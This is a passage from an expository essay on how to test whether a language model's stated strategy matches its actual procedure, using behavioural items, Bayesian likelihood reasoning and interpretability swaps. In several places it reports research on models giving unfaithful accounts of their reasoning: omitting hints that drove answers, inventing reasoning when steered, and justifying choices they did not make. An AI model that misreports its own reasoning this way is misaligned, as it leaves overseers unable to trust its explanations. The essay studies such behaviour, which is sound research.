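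NIE = E[ *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*ₕ(*x*, *c*) ]

where *p*ₕ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, and E is the average over questions. In other words, the researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the hint had led to. With a hint that a Stanford professor favored an option, that reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for every model and dataset, although it never mentioned the professor.

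Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% at *k* = 16. They take the increase with *k* as a sign that the model's reasoning was incomplete rather than false. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of these responses would reach 89% at *k* = 16 (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone who read just one of its explanations would have a 13% chance of seeing the professor mentioned.

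They reply that if mentions were a matter of luck, the chance should rise in a similar way for all hints, but it hardly rose when the hint was hidden in formatting. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the chance will also hardly rise if a model almost never mentions that kind of hint. They also acknowledge that the language model used to judge whether an explanation mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions. When they repeated the other checks using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, they reached the same conclusions.

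The indirect effect is the more convincing part of the reply. It shows that reasoning can help produce an answer even if it omits what prompted it. A person who hears that a professor favors option B may look for arguments for B, find some, and be persuaded by them. Their account of those arguments would be true but incomplete if it left out the professor's opinion.

The omission still matters for a prediction test. If the stated reasons are facts about cells that support option B, an observer should predict B whether or not the professor is mentioned. But the model chooses A when nobody mentions the professor, so the observer gets that item wrong whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

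Hints work as discriminating items only if the model follows them. In Young's study, the answer stayed the same in about 71% of hinted runs, and that share should grow if better models follow hints less often, as Mayne and colleagues expect. An unchanged answer is evidence against the strategy of following that hint, but it does not help to choose among the many strategies that ignore the hint, some of which may differ greatly from the one the model states.

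### Mistakes that fit only one strategy

Two procedures that give the same answers when carried out correctly may produce different errors when they go wrong. For addition, the stated strategy is carrying, and the alternative is combining an estimate of the sum's size with a memorized last digit, as in the trace of 36+59. The following errors are invented to show how a tester could use them to tell the two strategies apart.

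The wrong answer 85 to 36+59 doesn't separate the strategies, because a model could reach it either by forgetting the carry or by estimating the size of the sum badly. If the estimate were near 83 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85.

Suppose the model answers 63 to 32+41 instead of 73. The ones digits add up to 3, so a forgotten carry can't explain the error. An estimate near 62 would explain it, since 63 is the closest number to 62 that ends in 3. But a model that used carrying could still get 63 by adding 3 and 4 incorrectly. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which slips are likely under each strategy, because the more slips a strategy allows, the fewer errors can count against it.

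A large set of errors is more informative than any single error. Suppose a model made 200 mistakes on the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. If they all came from forgetting to carry from the ones column, they would all be among the 4,500 sums that require that carry, and each answer would be exactly 10 too low. If they came from poor estimates, and every sum was equally prone to them, about 90 would be among those 4,500 sums and about 110 among the rest, and some answers would be too high.

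Even a distinctive error may be left over from a procedure that the person or model no longer uses. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) reports that children who work out 8×4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or add wrongly and get 33. These are also the most common kinds of mistake among children who recall the answer from memory and adults who are short of time. Siegler proposes that children come to associate a problem with the answers they have given to it, including the wrong ones. An answer of 28 therefore suggests that someone once added fours, but not necessarily this time. A language model could learn such errors without ever using the method, since its training text contains other people's mistakes.

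A model that gets every sum right provides no errors to study. The tester can try longer numbers until the model makes errors, but those errors may not show how it adds 36+59, because it may use a different method for longer numbers. Siegler found, for example, that children tend to recall the answer when both numbers are small and to count when both are large. A tester who gave them only hard sums would see counting errors and could wrongly conclude that they count to get 2+1.

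### How long each answer takes

Correct answers can also be informative if the tester records how much effort went into them. Psychologists did this to find out how young children add. One possibility is that a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller, so that 3+6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time to answer should be

time = *a* + *b* × (the smaller number)

where *b* is the time for each count and *a* is the time for everything else, such as reading the problem and saying the answer. A child who counts from one would instead take a time that depends on the whole sum, and a child who remembers the answer would not count at all.

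The sums 9+1 and 5+5 are a good pair of items for telling two counting strategies apart. A child who counts up from the larger number counts once for 9+1 and five times for 5+5, while a child who counts from one counts ten times for each. The answers can't distinguish the strategies, because both strategies give 10 for both sums.

*Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts* reports an early experiment of this kind, which recorded both answers and times over three days. The children saw the same problems each day in a different order. The analysis concentrated on the third day, when they were used to the procedure and had been told to answer as quickly as possible. According to Siegler, over the following years the model of counting up from the larger number correctly predicted average times for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America,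 and in ordinary and special education. For 15 years, researchers widely accepted it as the way first and second graders add.

Siegler concluded in 1987 that children do not always add by counting up from the larger number. He timed them, as earlier researchers had, but also asked how they had solved each problem. Their average times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number. Yet the children reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, and most children used at least three.

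The times largely supported the children's reports. On trials where the children said they had counted up from the larger number, the model explained 86% of the variation in times, more than it did for the data as a whole. On trials where they reported some other approach, it never explained as much as 40%.

The way children chose their methods may partly explain why the model fit the averages even though they used it on a minority of trials. They tended to recall the answer, which is quick, when both numbers were small, and to count from one, which is slow, when both were large. A mixture of just those two methods would make average times rise with the smaller number, even if nobody ever counted up from the larger one.

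This result casts doubt on scoring a stated strategy by its average agreement with a model's behavior. It also suggests a better test, which is to ask the model for its strategy on every item, group the items by reported strategy, and check whether each group shows the errors or effort that strategy predicts. A model that always gave the textbook explanation would do badly, because the items it labeled as carrying would look no different from the others. For models that reason in writing, the length of the reasoning could serve as a rough measure of effort, though it also depends on how much the model tends to write.

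Children's reports were not always reliable, however. In a later study with Eric Jenkins, Siegler followed nine children aged 4 and 5 who did not yet count up from the larger number. A camera recorded the children as they solved seven problems a day for about 30 sessions and explained after each problem what they had done. Seven discovered the method. Some recognized that it was new and quicker, but others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

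The same study shows that items designed to tell two strategies apart can change which strategy people use. Siegler and Jenkins introduced sums such as 24+3 and 2+23, which are very hard to do by counting from one but easy by counting up from the larger number. Within two sessions, the children's use of the easier method rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which they counted, and it stayed high when the ordinary sums came back. This is another reason to give a language model each item in a fresh conversation.

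### What a finite test can settle

Testers can pose only a limited number of items, but for some simple machines, a finite test can prove that two of them will always give the same answers. A 1956 paper by the mathematician Edward Moore founded the theory of such tests. The paper concerns machines with a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the machine receives an input, and its current state and that input determine its output and next state.

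If two states of a machine with *n* states ever lead to different outputs, they do so on some sequence of at most *n* − 1 inputs. We can prove this by grouping states that give the same output to every single input, then regrouping them by their outputs to every sequence of two inputs, then three, and so on. Each time the sequences get longer, either at least one group splits or no group will ever split again. There are at least two groups after one input, unless all the states behave alike, and there can never be more than *n*, so the splitting must be over by *n* − 1 inputs.

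We can compare two machines with *n* and *m* states by treating them as parts of one machine with *n* + *m* states. If any input sequence makes their outputs differ, some sequence of at most *n* + *m* − 1 inputs does. So if a tester restarts both machines before each sequence and finds that their outputs match on every sequence of *n* + *m* − 1 inputs, the outputs will match on every longer sequence too.

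Adding by carrying is a machine of this kind. It reads the two numbers one column at a time from the right, writes a digit for each column, and needs only two states, one for a carried 1 and one for no carry. Suppose a sealed box also reads numbers this way, and the tester knows it has at most two states. The bound is then 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 columns, so trying every sum of two three-digit numbers would be enough.

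Lee and Yannakakis describe a method that needs only 200 sums. A hundred add two single digits, such as 7+8, to test every pair of digits with no carry coming in. The other hundred add two numbers that end in 5, such as 75+85, to test every pair with a carry coming in. An extra column of zeros at the left shows whether a carry came out. If the box gets all 200 right, it will correctly add numbers of any length.

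In this special case, the answers do show something about the procedure. Lee and Yannakakis note that if a machine has no redundant states, a box that matches it and has no more states than it does must have the same states under different names. So the box must have one state that stands for a carried 1. The answers still don't show how the box finds the digit for each column. It might count or look the digit up in a table.

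These conclusions depend on knowing how many states the box could have, which we can't learn from its answers. Lee and Yannakakis point out that without a limit on the number of states, one can always build a machine that passes a given test and fails afterward. With enough extra states, a box could count the columns, add the first ten correctly, and then start dropping carries, and it would still pass all 200 sums. Even a box that never made a mistake could differ internally from the two-state machine. With three states, it might use one for column totals from 10 to 14 and another for higher totals, and treat the two states alike from then on.

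A language model has so many possible internal states that no tester could come close to reaching a bound of this kind. If two procedures agree on every input, no separating sequence exists, so a higher bound would not help.

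## How much should a passed or failed test count?

No practical test can prove which strategy a language model uses, but the model's answers can make one strategy more probable than another. The size of that change depends on how likely those answers would be under each strategy.

The likelihood of some answers under a strategy is the probability that the model would give them if it used that strategy. Let *E* be the answers, S the stated strategy and R a rival. The likelihood ratio is

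P(*E* | S) / P(*E* | R)

A ratio above 1 favors S, a ratio below 1 favors R, and a ratio of exactly 1 favors neither. Philosophers call this rule the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* points out that only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, not their size. A long list of answers may be improbable under every strategy and still be strong evidence for one strategy over another, if the first made it a thousand times more probable.

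How probable S is after the test also depends on how probable it was before. Bayes' theorem combines the two, here in a form from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*:

P(S | *E*) / P(R | *E*) = [P(*E* | S) / P(*E* | R)] × [P(S) / P(R)]

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The encyclopedia's example is an HIV test that comes back positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is about 20. A positive result raises the probability of infection to 69% if 10% of people in the patient's risk group have HIV, but only to 2% if 0.1% have it.

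### Twenty passes

Suppose a model says it uses strategy S, and the tester is considering two rival strategies, R1 and R2. Before the test, the tester gives S a probability of 0.5, R1 0.3 and R2 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) R1's answers match S's on 90% of ordinary items, and R2's match on every item. The model passes an item if it gives the same answer as S.

If the model never slips, 20 passes in a row are certain under S and R2 but have a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, under R1. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives 0.5 for S, 0.036 for R1 and 0.2 for R2. Dividing each result by their total, so that they add up to 1, gives updated probabilities of about 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27.

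R1 has lost most of its probability to S and R2, which split it 5 to 2, matching their starting odds. No answer can change those odds, because S and R2 give every answer the same probability. Even if the passes ruled out R1 completely, S would reach only 0.5/(0.5+0.2), or about 0.71.

The probability of S approaches its ceiling in fewer passes when the items discriminate better between S and R1. Suppose the tester picks items on which R1 would match S only 10% of the time. Three passes then have a probability of 0.001 under R1. Starting from the original probabilities, these three passes raise the probability of S to within 0.001 of its ceiling, closer than 20 ordinary passes did.

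This limit applies generally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, if two hypotheses make every possible observation equally likely, no evidence can change their relative odds.

Rivals like R2 also turn up in real research. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, describes two models of how people quickly choose between two options. In one, evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. In the other, the brain predicts what it would sense under each option, compares the predictions with noisy input, and updates the probability of each option. Under certain assumptions, researchers can translate either model into the other so that both predict the same choices and spread of reaction times. Those who prefer the second model therefore have to argue for it on other grounds, such as its more explicit account of how sensory input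 becomes evidence.

The tester's three probabilities also don't account for strategies that nobody has thought of. If the tester reserves 0.1 for those and shrinks the other three in proportion, the ceiling for S is between 0.62 and 0.71, depending on how often the unknown strategies would match S, which nobody can calculate without knowing what those strategies are.

### One failure

Real models make mistakes. Suppose that a model using S or R2 errs on 5% of items, and that the figures for R1 already include its errors. The probability of failing one of the discriminating items is then 0.05 under S and R2, and 0.9 under R1. From the original probabilities, a single failure lowers the probability of S to 0.08 and raises that of R1 to 0.89.

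| Result, each time from the original probabilities | S | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20 passes on ordinary items, no slips | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 passes on discriminating items, no slips | 0.71 | 0.0004 | 0.29 |
| 1 pass on a discriminating item, 5% slips | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 1 failure on a discriminating item, 5% slips | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

The failure lowers S by 0.42, while a pass on the same item would have raised it by only 0.18. The changes differ in size because the tester expected a pass, with a probability of 0.5×0.95 + 0.3×0.1 + 0.2×0.95, or about 0.70. The possible changes in S, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out, since otherwise the tester should have started with a different value for S. The less likely result therefore moves S further.

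We usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, because people tend to test strategies they already find plausible, on items that most of the rivals would pass too. A pass can tell us more when the strategy is implausible. If S had started at 0.05, R1 at 0.93 and R2 at 0.02, a pass on a discriminating item would have raised S to 0.30, while a failure would have lowered it by less than 0.05.

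A failure on an ordinary item is also weaker evidence. It would lower the probability of S only from 0.50 to 0.38, because R1 usually passes those items too. No failure helps to decide between S and R2, because their probabilities fall together.

### Slips, randomness and changes of strategy

If the failure was a slip, further items should show it. Two passes on new discriminating items would bring S back up from 0.08 to 0.66. The tester should vary the items, because a model that always makes the same mistake on one item will keep failing it.

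The tester also has to set the slip rate before the test. With a rate of 30% instead of 5%, the same failure would leave S at 0.31, so anyone who can adjust the rate afterward can excuse almost any failure. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) shows a way to measure slips separately, using a game in which the best strategy is to choose at random with particular probabilities. A model might do badly because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow the ones it picks. To isolate the second problem, the study gives models the probabilities and checks how closely their choices match them, with no opponent and no prizes. A tester could likewise instruct a model to use S and count its departures, although the model may slip at a different rate without that instruction.

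When a strategy involves chance, no single answer can rule it out, but many answers together can be strong evidence against it. Suppose a model says it picks between two equally good apartments at random, and it picks the first one listed 72 times out of 100. The encyclopedia works through the same numbers for a coin, where 72 heads in 100 tosses favor a 3/4 chance of heads over a fair coin by nearly 18,000 to 1. Even someone who had thought a fair coin 100 times more plausible should change their mind.

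A failure can also mean that the model used S on other items but not on this one, much as the children Siegler studied switched between ways of adding. Language models can switch too. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), a model sometimes eliminated hypotheses and sometimes used a simpler strategy. It used elimination more often when there were more hypotheses, and slightly less often when it had more trials available.

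The tester can check for switching by treating a mixture of strategies as another rival. A model that uses S on 80% of items and R1 on the rest, in no obvious pattern, would pass about 78% of the discriminating items. If a model passes eight out of ten, the result favors this mixture over S by 4 to 1, and over R1 by about 800,000 to 1. The tester can then reasonably conclude that the model often does what it says, which would be lost if the result were recorded only as "failed."

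Asking a model about its strategy may change the strategy. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found, in an experiment on affordable housing, that asking models for a rationale before their answer changed one-fifth to more than one-third of the main choices. So if a model explains its strategy in one conversation and answers in another, it may fail a test of a strategy that it did use while explaining.

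### Where the starting probabilities come from

Some disagreements about starting probabilities soon stop mattering. If R1 had started at 0.9, with S and R2 sharing the rest 5 to 2, three passes on discriminating items would still have brought S to 0.71. But no answer from the model can change the odds between S and R2. A tester who starts with S and R2 equally likely will never put S above 0.5, and will never agree on those odds with a tester who started at 5 to 2.

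Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, leave out starting probabilities. They would report that 20 passes favor S over R1 by about 8 to 1 and don't favor S over R2. This keeps the evidence separate from anyone's opinions, but it doesn't show how probable S is. The ratio itself may also be hard to interpret. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had championed the law of likelihood, later doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application.

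Simplicity is one possible source of starting probabilities. It gives a good reason to dismiss contrived rivals, such as an adding machine that starts dropping carries after the tenth column. But how simple a strategy is depends on how it is described. In English, "stop at the first difference" is shorter than "add 4, 2 and 1 points and compare the totals". In a neural network, which is built largely from weighted sums, adding points may well be simpler. The encyclopedia makes a related point with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green before 2030 and blue from then on. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form, so their form can't explain why the first is more plausible.

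The model's architecture provides stronger evidence, because it can rule procedures out. A standard language model runs a fixed number of layers for each piece of text, so a one-word answer can't come from a procedure that needs more successive steps than those layers can perform. This usually leaves several candidates, though, and two-digit addition is easy enough that both carrying and estimating could fit. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, note a similar limit for models that researchers build to have a known structure. The design fixes the parts and their connections, but not how each part works.

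Training data could also favor S, since a model that has read many worked sums with carrying might have learned to carry. But if the model would describe carrying however it added, as Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude implies, its explanation is as probable under R2 as under S and can't change the odds between them. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations have a small predictive advantage, which is a reason to favor a stated strategy over rivals that give different answers, such as R1, but not over R2.

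For the HIV test, the starting probability came from the infection rate in the patient's group. The best basis for a starting probability here would be to look inside many similar models and find what fraction of those that state S use it. For addition, researchers have traced only a few models and found different methods, so there is no reliable rate to use.

### Strategies stated after the answers

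A model asked to explain answers it has already given can choose a strategy that fits them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses this problem for language models that explain people's decisions. Wang asks whether a weaker system, such as one that is told the decision and then writes a plausible reason for it, would have done just as well. One check Wang suggests is to swap the outcome and see whether the explanation changes to match.

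Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a swap of this kind on 15 language models. Wu asked each model to choose the better of two responses, then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one and asked why. Nine models almost always objected. But when their first reply gave only the choice, without reasons, some models became much easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time instead of 1.5%. People did worse in a similar test, missing 91% of the swaps. If a person or model will justify either choice, a justification that fits the choice is no evidence of the real reason for it.

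Having a model write its strategy first is only a partial safeguard, because its answer may already be settled. When Cox and colleagues altered models' internal states to push them toward a wrong answer, the models sometimes made up reasoning to support it.

Twenty passes count equally against R1 whether the model states S before or after answering. But the timing can change how probable S was before the passes are counted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason gives it extra weight. Suppose that without the model's statement, S would have a probability of only 0.1, with R1 at 0.54 and R2 at 0.36. If the model made up the statement to fit its answers, the ceiling for S is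 0.22 instead of 0.71.

The encyclopedia also describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person correctly predicts all 99 tosses in advance and also predicts heads for the next one. We would trust only the second person's prediction, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than a reliable method. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts its own answers probably has some reliable method for predicting them. But that method may not be S, because R2 predicts the same answers.

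Fitting a strategy to past answers can also turn slips into rules. Suppose a model using S passes 19 of 20 items and slips on one. Someone who has seen the answers could state a new strategy, "use S, except on that item", which fits all 20. With a 5% slip rate, the likelihood ratio favors the new strategy by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, raises this sort of objection to the law of likelihood in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), arguing that anyone who looks for a good fit can easily find a rival with a higher likelihood.

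Starting probabilities can answer the objection in this case. The exception could have been any of the 20 items, so even if "S with one exception" were as plausible overall as plain S, each particular exception would get only a twentieth of that probability. Multiplying the factor of 19 in favor of the new strategy by 1/20 gives 0.95, which leaves it slightly less probable than S. It is more practical to test both strategies on new items like the supposed exception.

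The answers used to construct a strategy can still support it. Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from the students' scores. The average is sure to fit the scores, but they are still excellent evidence for it. A model's choices can support a claim such as "the model always chose the apartment with a station" in the same way, because the claim only summarizes them.

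For claims about steps, the philosopher John Worrall's distinction between conditional and unconditional support is more useful. Suppose a model prefers a station to a balcony and pets together. If we already know that it adds points, we can infer from this choice that the station is worth more than the other two combined. But the choice is no evidence that the model adds points, because a model that stopped at the first difference between the options would make the same choice.

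### Can passes justify a claim about the procedure?

Oh and Jin's argument seems to show that passes can't justify belief in S at all. They consider scientists who train a model to predict something in nature and then explain how the model works. Even if the model always predicts correctly and the explanation describes it correctly, they argue, these two credentials don't justify a claim about how nature produces the result. Another model could make the same predictions in a different way, and a scientist who relied on an equally accurate explanation of that model would have the same credentials but a false belief about nature. Oh and Jin conclude that the credentials can't be what justifies a true belief, because they would be just as good if the belief were false.

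The structure they discuss is the causal organization of the natural phenomenon, not of the model. They assume that the explanation correctly describes the model, but this is what is in doubt for a stated strategy, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly.

We can adapt the argument by treating the language model as the phenomenon and S as a scientist's model of it. The credential is then a perfect score on the prediction test, which the language model would also earn if it used R2. One of Oh and Jin's examples is closer to R1. Networks trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays relied partly on irrelevant markings, and their performance fell by about half at new hospitals. Wider testing exposes a rival like R1, but not one that agrees with S on every item.

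The adapted argument is right that passes can't favor S over R2. But they can still give some justification for S by counting against R1, which is how S rose from 0.50 to 0.68. Taken strictly, the principle would also rule out much ordinary knowledge. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees reads the same in a cold room as a working one does in a warm room, yet reading a thermometer usually justifies a belief about the temperature, because stuck thermometers are rare.

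Oh and Jin reply that their rival isn't rare. They argue that machine-learning models ordinarily track a target through a structure unlike its own. The corresponding claim about a stated strategy is that R2 deserves a substantial starting probability. If R2 starts at 0.2, passes can raise S only to about 0.71. If other evidence had put R2 at 0.005 and R1 at 0.495, enough passes would raise S to 0.99, even though R2 would also have passed every item.

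## What do experiments inside the model add?

Two procedures that give the same answers can respond differently when someone changes one of their steps. Experiments inside a model can therefore count against a rival like R2, which matches the stated strategy on every item. In most of these experiments, the researcher intervenes by changing a written step or an internal state to see what happens to the answer. Sometimes recording the internal states is enough.

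### Two networks that behave alike

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way. Each has four units that are either on or off and all update at once. The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads one unit as the output two updates later.

In one network of four units, each unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. After one update, units 2, 3 and 4 have each combined the input with two of the other starting values. At the next update, unit 1 combines those three results to give the output. This total counts the input three times and every other starting value twice. Counting a value twice doesn't affect whether the total is odd, so the output would always equal the input if the units made no mistakes. The units are right only 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of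 the time, and the output equals the input 57.8% of the time.

The other network is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3, the output, copies unit 2. Each copy is right 69.7% of the time. The output equals the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, and the probability of that is 0.697² + 0.303², or 57.8% again.

Someone who only sets the input and reads the output after two updates will never get evidence about which network it is. Recording one unit between the updates gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

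He and colleagues measure what an experiment can reveal by its information distance, D*. Suppose the claim is that a network works in some particular way, *M* is how it actually works, and *M′* is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Then

D* = max min Σₐ *w*ₐ KL( P(*y* | *a*, *M*) ‖ P(*y* | *a*, *M′*) )

Here *a* is a type of trial, such as setting the input and recording unit 2, *w*ₐ is the share of trials of that type, and *y* is the result. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average amount one trial adds to the log likelihood ratio for *M* over *M′*. Taking the minimum finds the false mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from *M*, and taking the maximum finds the mix of trials that distinguishes them best.

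If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that accepts a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to accept a true one eventually, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so the minimum is about 30 trials if D* is 0.1 and about 3,000 if D* is 0.001. D* is zero for the claim that a model chooses apartments by stopping at the first difference when the tester records only its choices, because a model that adds 4, 2 and 1 points would make the same choices.

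Recording more of a network doesn't always help. He and colleagues also describe a network with two hidden units. Recordings of the other units, however long, fit two different versions of this network equally well, but an experiment that set the value of one hidden unit could tell the versions apart.

### Changing a written step

The steps in a chain of thought are the easiest to change. A tester can delete a step, corrupt it, or hide it. A hidden step stays in the text, but the tester blocks the model's attention to it. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text.

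In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe an influential 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them. The answer often stayed the same. It also often stayed the same when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis.

Corrupting a step can be more informative than deleting it, because a corrupted step can lead to a specific wrong answer. Suppose a model working out 36+59 writes that 6+9 is 15, and the tester changes the next step to carry 0 instead of 1. If the model relies on that step, it should answer 85. If it still answers 95, it may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

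A model may also be able to recover a missing step from the rest of the text. Dalton tested this with Olmo-3-7B, a small open model with released versions from successive stages of training. In each of 51 four-digit sums, the written working contained a step that established a carry and a later step that used it. Hiding only the step that used the carry changed the digit in that column about as often as hiding a random step did. But for the fully trained version, hiding both steps changed the digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair did.

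A tester who hid only one step might have concluded that the written carries made no difference. But hiding both steps also changed other digits and affected whether the model finished its answer, so Dalton does not attribute all of the disruption to the lost carry.

Written reasoning can also help a model that did not write it. When Dalton gave the fully trained version's reasoning to two earlier versions, they got more sums right than with their own or each other's. The earlier versions may have calculated from the reasoning, checked their work against it, or just copied its result.

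### Swapping an internal state

When a model answers in one word, there are no written steps to change, so a tester has to change its internal states. A common method is to replace a state with the corresponding state from another item. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating information inside language models, illustrate this with carrying:

1. Run the model on 17+25. Carrying gives 42, with a 1 carried from the ones column.
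2. Run it on 30+47, where there is no carry, and save the state that is thought to hold the carry.
3. Run it on 17+25 again, but put the saved state in place of the original one.
4. Check whether the model now answers 32.

If the model adds by carrying, it should answer 32 instead of the correct 42 when someone removes the carried 1. A model that didn't use the replaced state would still answer 42.

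Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their trace showed a feature for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When they suppressed that feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. As Šekrst and Geld point out, these features belong to a readable stand-in for the model, which might misrepresent how the original works. But the researchers saw the answer change in the original model, where predictions from a bad stand-in would tend to fail.

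He and colleagues used swaps to find how many parts of a network carry a piece of information. They trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Suppose a network has read 110, which has an even number of 1s, and the tester replaces the states of some units with their states after reading 100. If those units carry the running result, the network should continue as if the count were odd.

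All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but they differed in how many units they needed. The smallest set of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Accuracy alone could not have been used to find these differences. They don't show that the networks would need different explanations in ordinary words, because a network that keeps its tally in two units may be using the same strategy as one that keeps it in three.

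He and colleagues then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Their claims were about attention heads, the parts of a model that carry out attention. Each claim was that some set of at most a given number of heads could carry the answer in a particular task, such as recalling a country's capital. Before testing each claim, the researchers recorded it and the number of swaps they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. In one family, all the models were at least 99.9% accurate at recalling capitals, but one needed two heads and two others needed three.

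The formula explains why the number of swaps needed varies so widely. Suppose a tester wants to show, with α = 0.05, that a certain set of heads carries the answer in more than 90% of swaps. If the true rate is 98%, the test needs a minimum of about 58 swaps on average, but if the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. Testers who skip this calculation can easily accept false claims. In He and colleagues' simulations, reading the result straight off 100 prompts meant accepting 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

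The certified claims are about where a model holds the information behind its answer. Knowing that two heads carry the name of a capital does not show how the model found that name, so certifying 220 such claims falls short of confirming 220 stated strategies.

### Information a model holds but may not use

Researchers often look for a step by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from a model's internal states. Even if a probe can detect whether a sum involves a carry, the model may not use a carry step to add.

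A probe that detects a carry in a model's internal states could be computing the carry itself. A model given 36+59 has to represent the 6 and the 9. If its states reflect the sizes of these digits, a probe can add them and check whether the total reaches 10, even if the model never does so. A successful probe shows that the states contain enough information to work out the carry. The written problem also contains that information, so the probe's success does not show that the model worked out the carry.

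Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four properties that people often confuse: a state contains information, researchers can attribute part of the model's output to that state, disturbing the state changes the output, and the model uses the information. None of the first three guarantees the fourth. For example, disturbing almost any important state will change the output, whatever information it holds.

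Dalton's probes could read carries from Olmo-3-7B about equally well before and after the later stages of training. To test whether the model used this information, Dalton chose pairs of sums with opposite carries coming into one column but the same carry going out. For example, if the column adds 2 and 3, swapping the incoming carry should change its digit from 5 to 6, or from 6 to 5, and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. A swap succeeded only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

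Dalton tried two kinds of swap on 64 pairs. The first exchanged only part of a state, using a method that learns from examples which part to exchange. It produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in an early version of the model and for eight (12.5%) in the fully trained version. The second replaced the entire states at a chosen layer and stretch of text, and never produced the predicted answer. Pushing the states in the directions found by the probes did not reliably control the carry either.

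These failures might mean that the model doesn't use a carry, but Dalton warns that they aren't enough to establish that. The carry could be spread over many parts of the network or stored in a form that these methods can't isolate. The swaps might have been in the wrong places, or the learning method might have missed the right part of the state. The model might also use something other than the carry taught in schools.

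A failed swap is therefore usually weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a swap has a 30% chance of working if the model carries and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A success favors carrying by 30 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only about 1.4 to 1.

### When the carry and the tens digit change together

A successful swap can also mislead if a rival explanation predicts the same result. Mueller and colleagues looked for a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, first using pairs of sums in which only one sum had a carry. Swaps in the middle layers seemed to work, as if the researchers had found the carry.

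The researchers concluded that they had probably found the tens digit of the answer rather than the carry. One of the benchmark's examples pairs 17+75=92 with 11+71=82. Removing the carry from 17+75 should change the answer to 82. But moving a state that means "the answer has 8 in the tens place" from 11+71 to 17+75 would also produce 82. The carry and the tens digit always changed together in these pairs, so swapping states could not show which of them the state held.

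Swaps, like ordinary test items, need to be chosen so that competing explanations predict different results. Swapping between 17+25=42 and 30+47=77 does this, because moving a carry of 0 into 17+25 should give 32, while moving a tens digit of 7 should give 72. When Mueller and colleagues used random pairs, the apparent carry variable failed completely.

Across both kinds of pair, the results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance, and those for Llama showed only faint signs of a carry. The same methods worked much better on multiple-choice questions, where Mueller and colleagues looked for a state that holds the position of the correct option. In Llama's best layer, swapping that state had the predicted effect 91% of the time. So the methods can find a variable when it takes a suitable form. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store one in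 a more complicated way.

### Small networks that do carry

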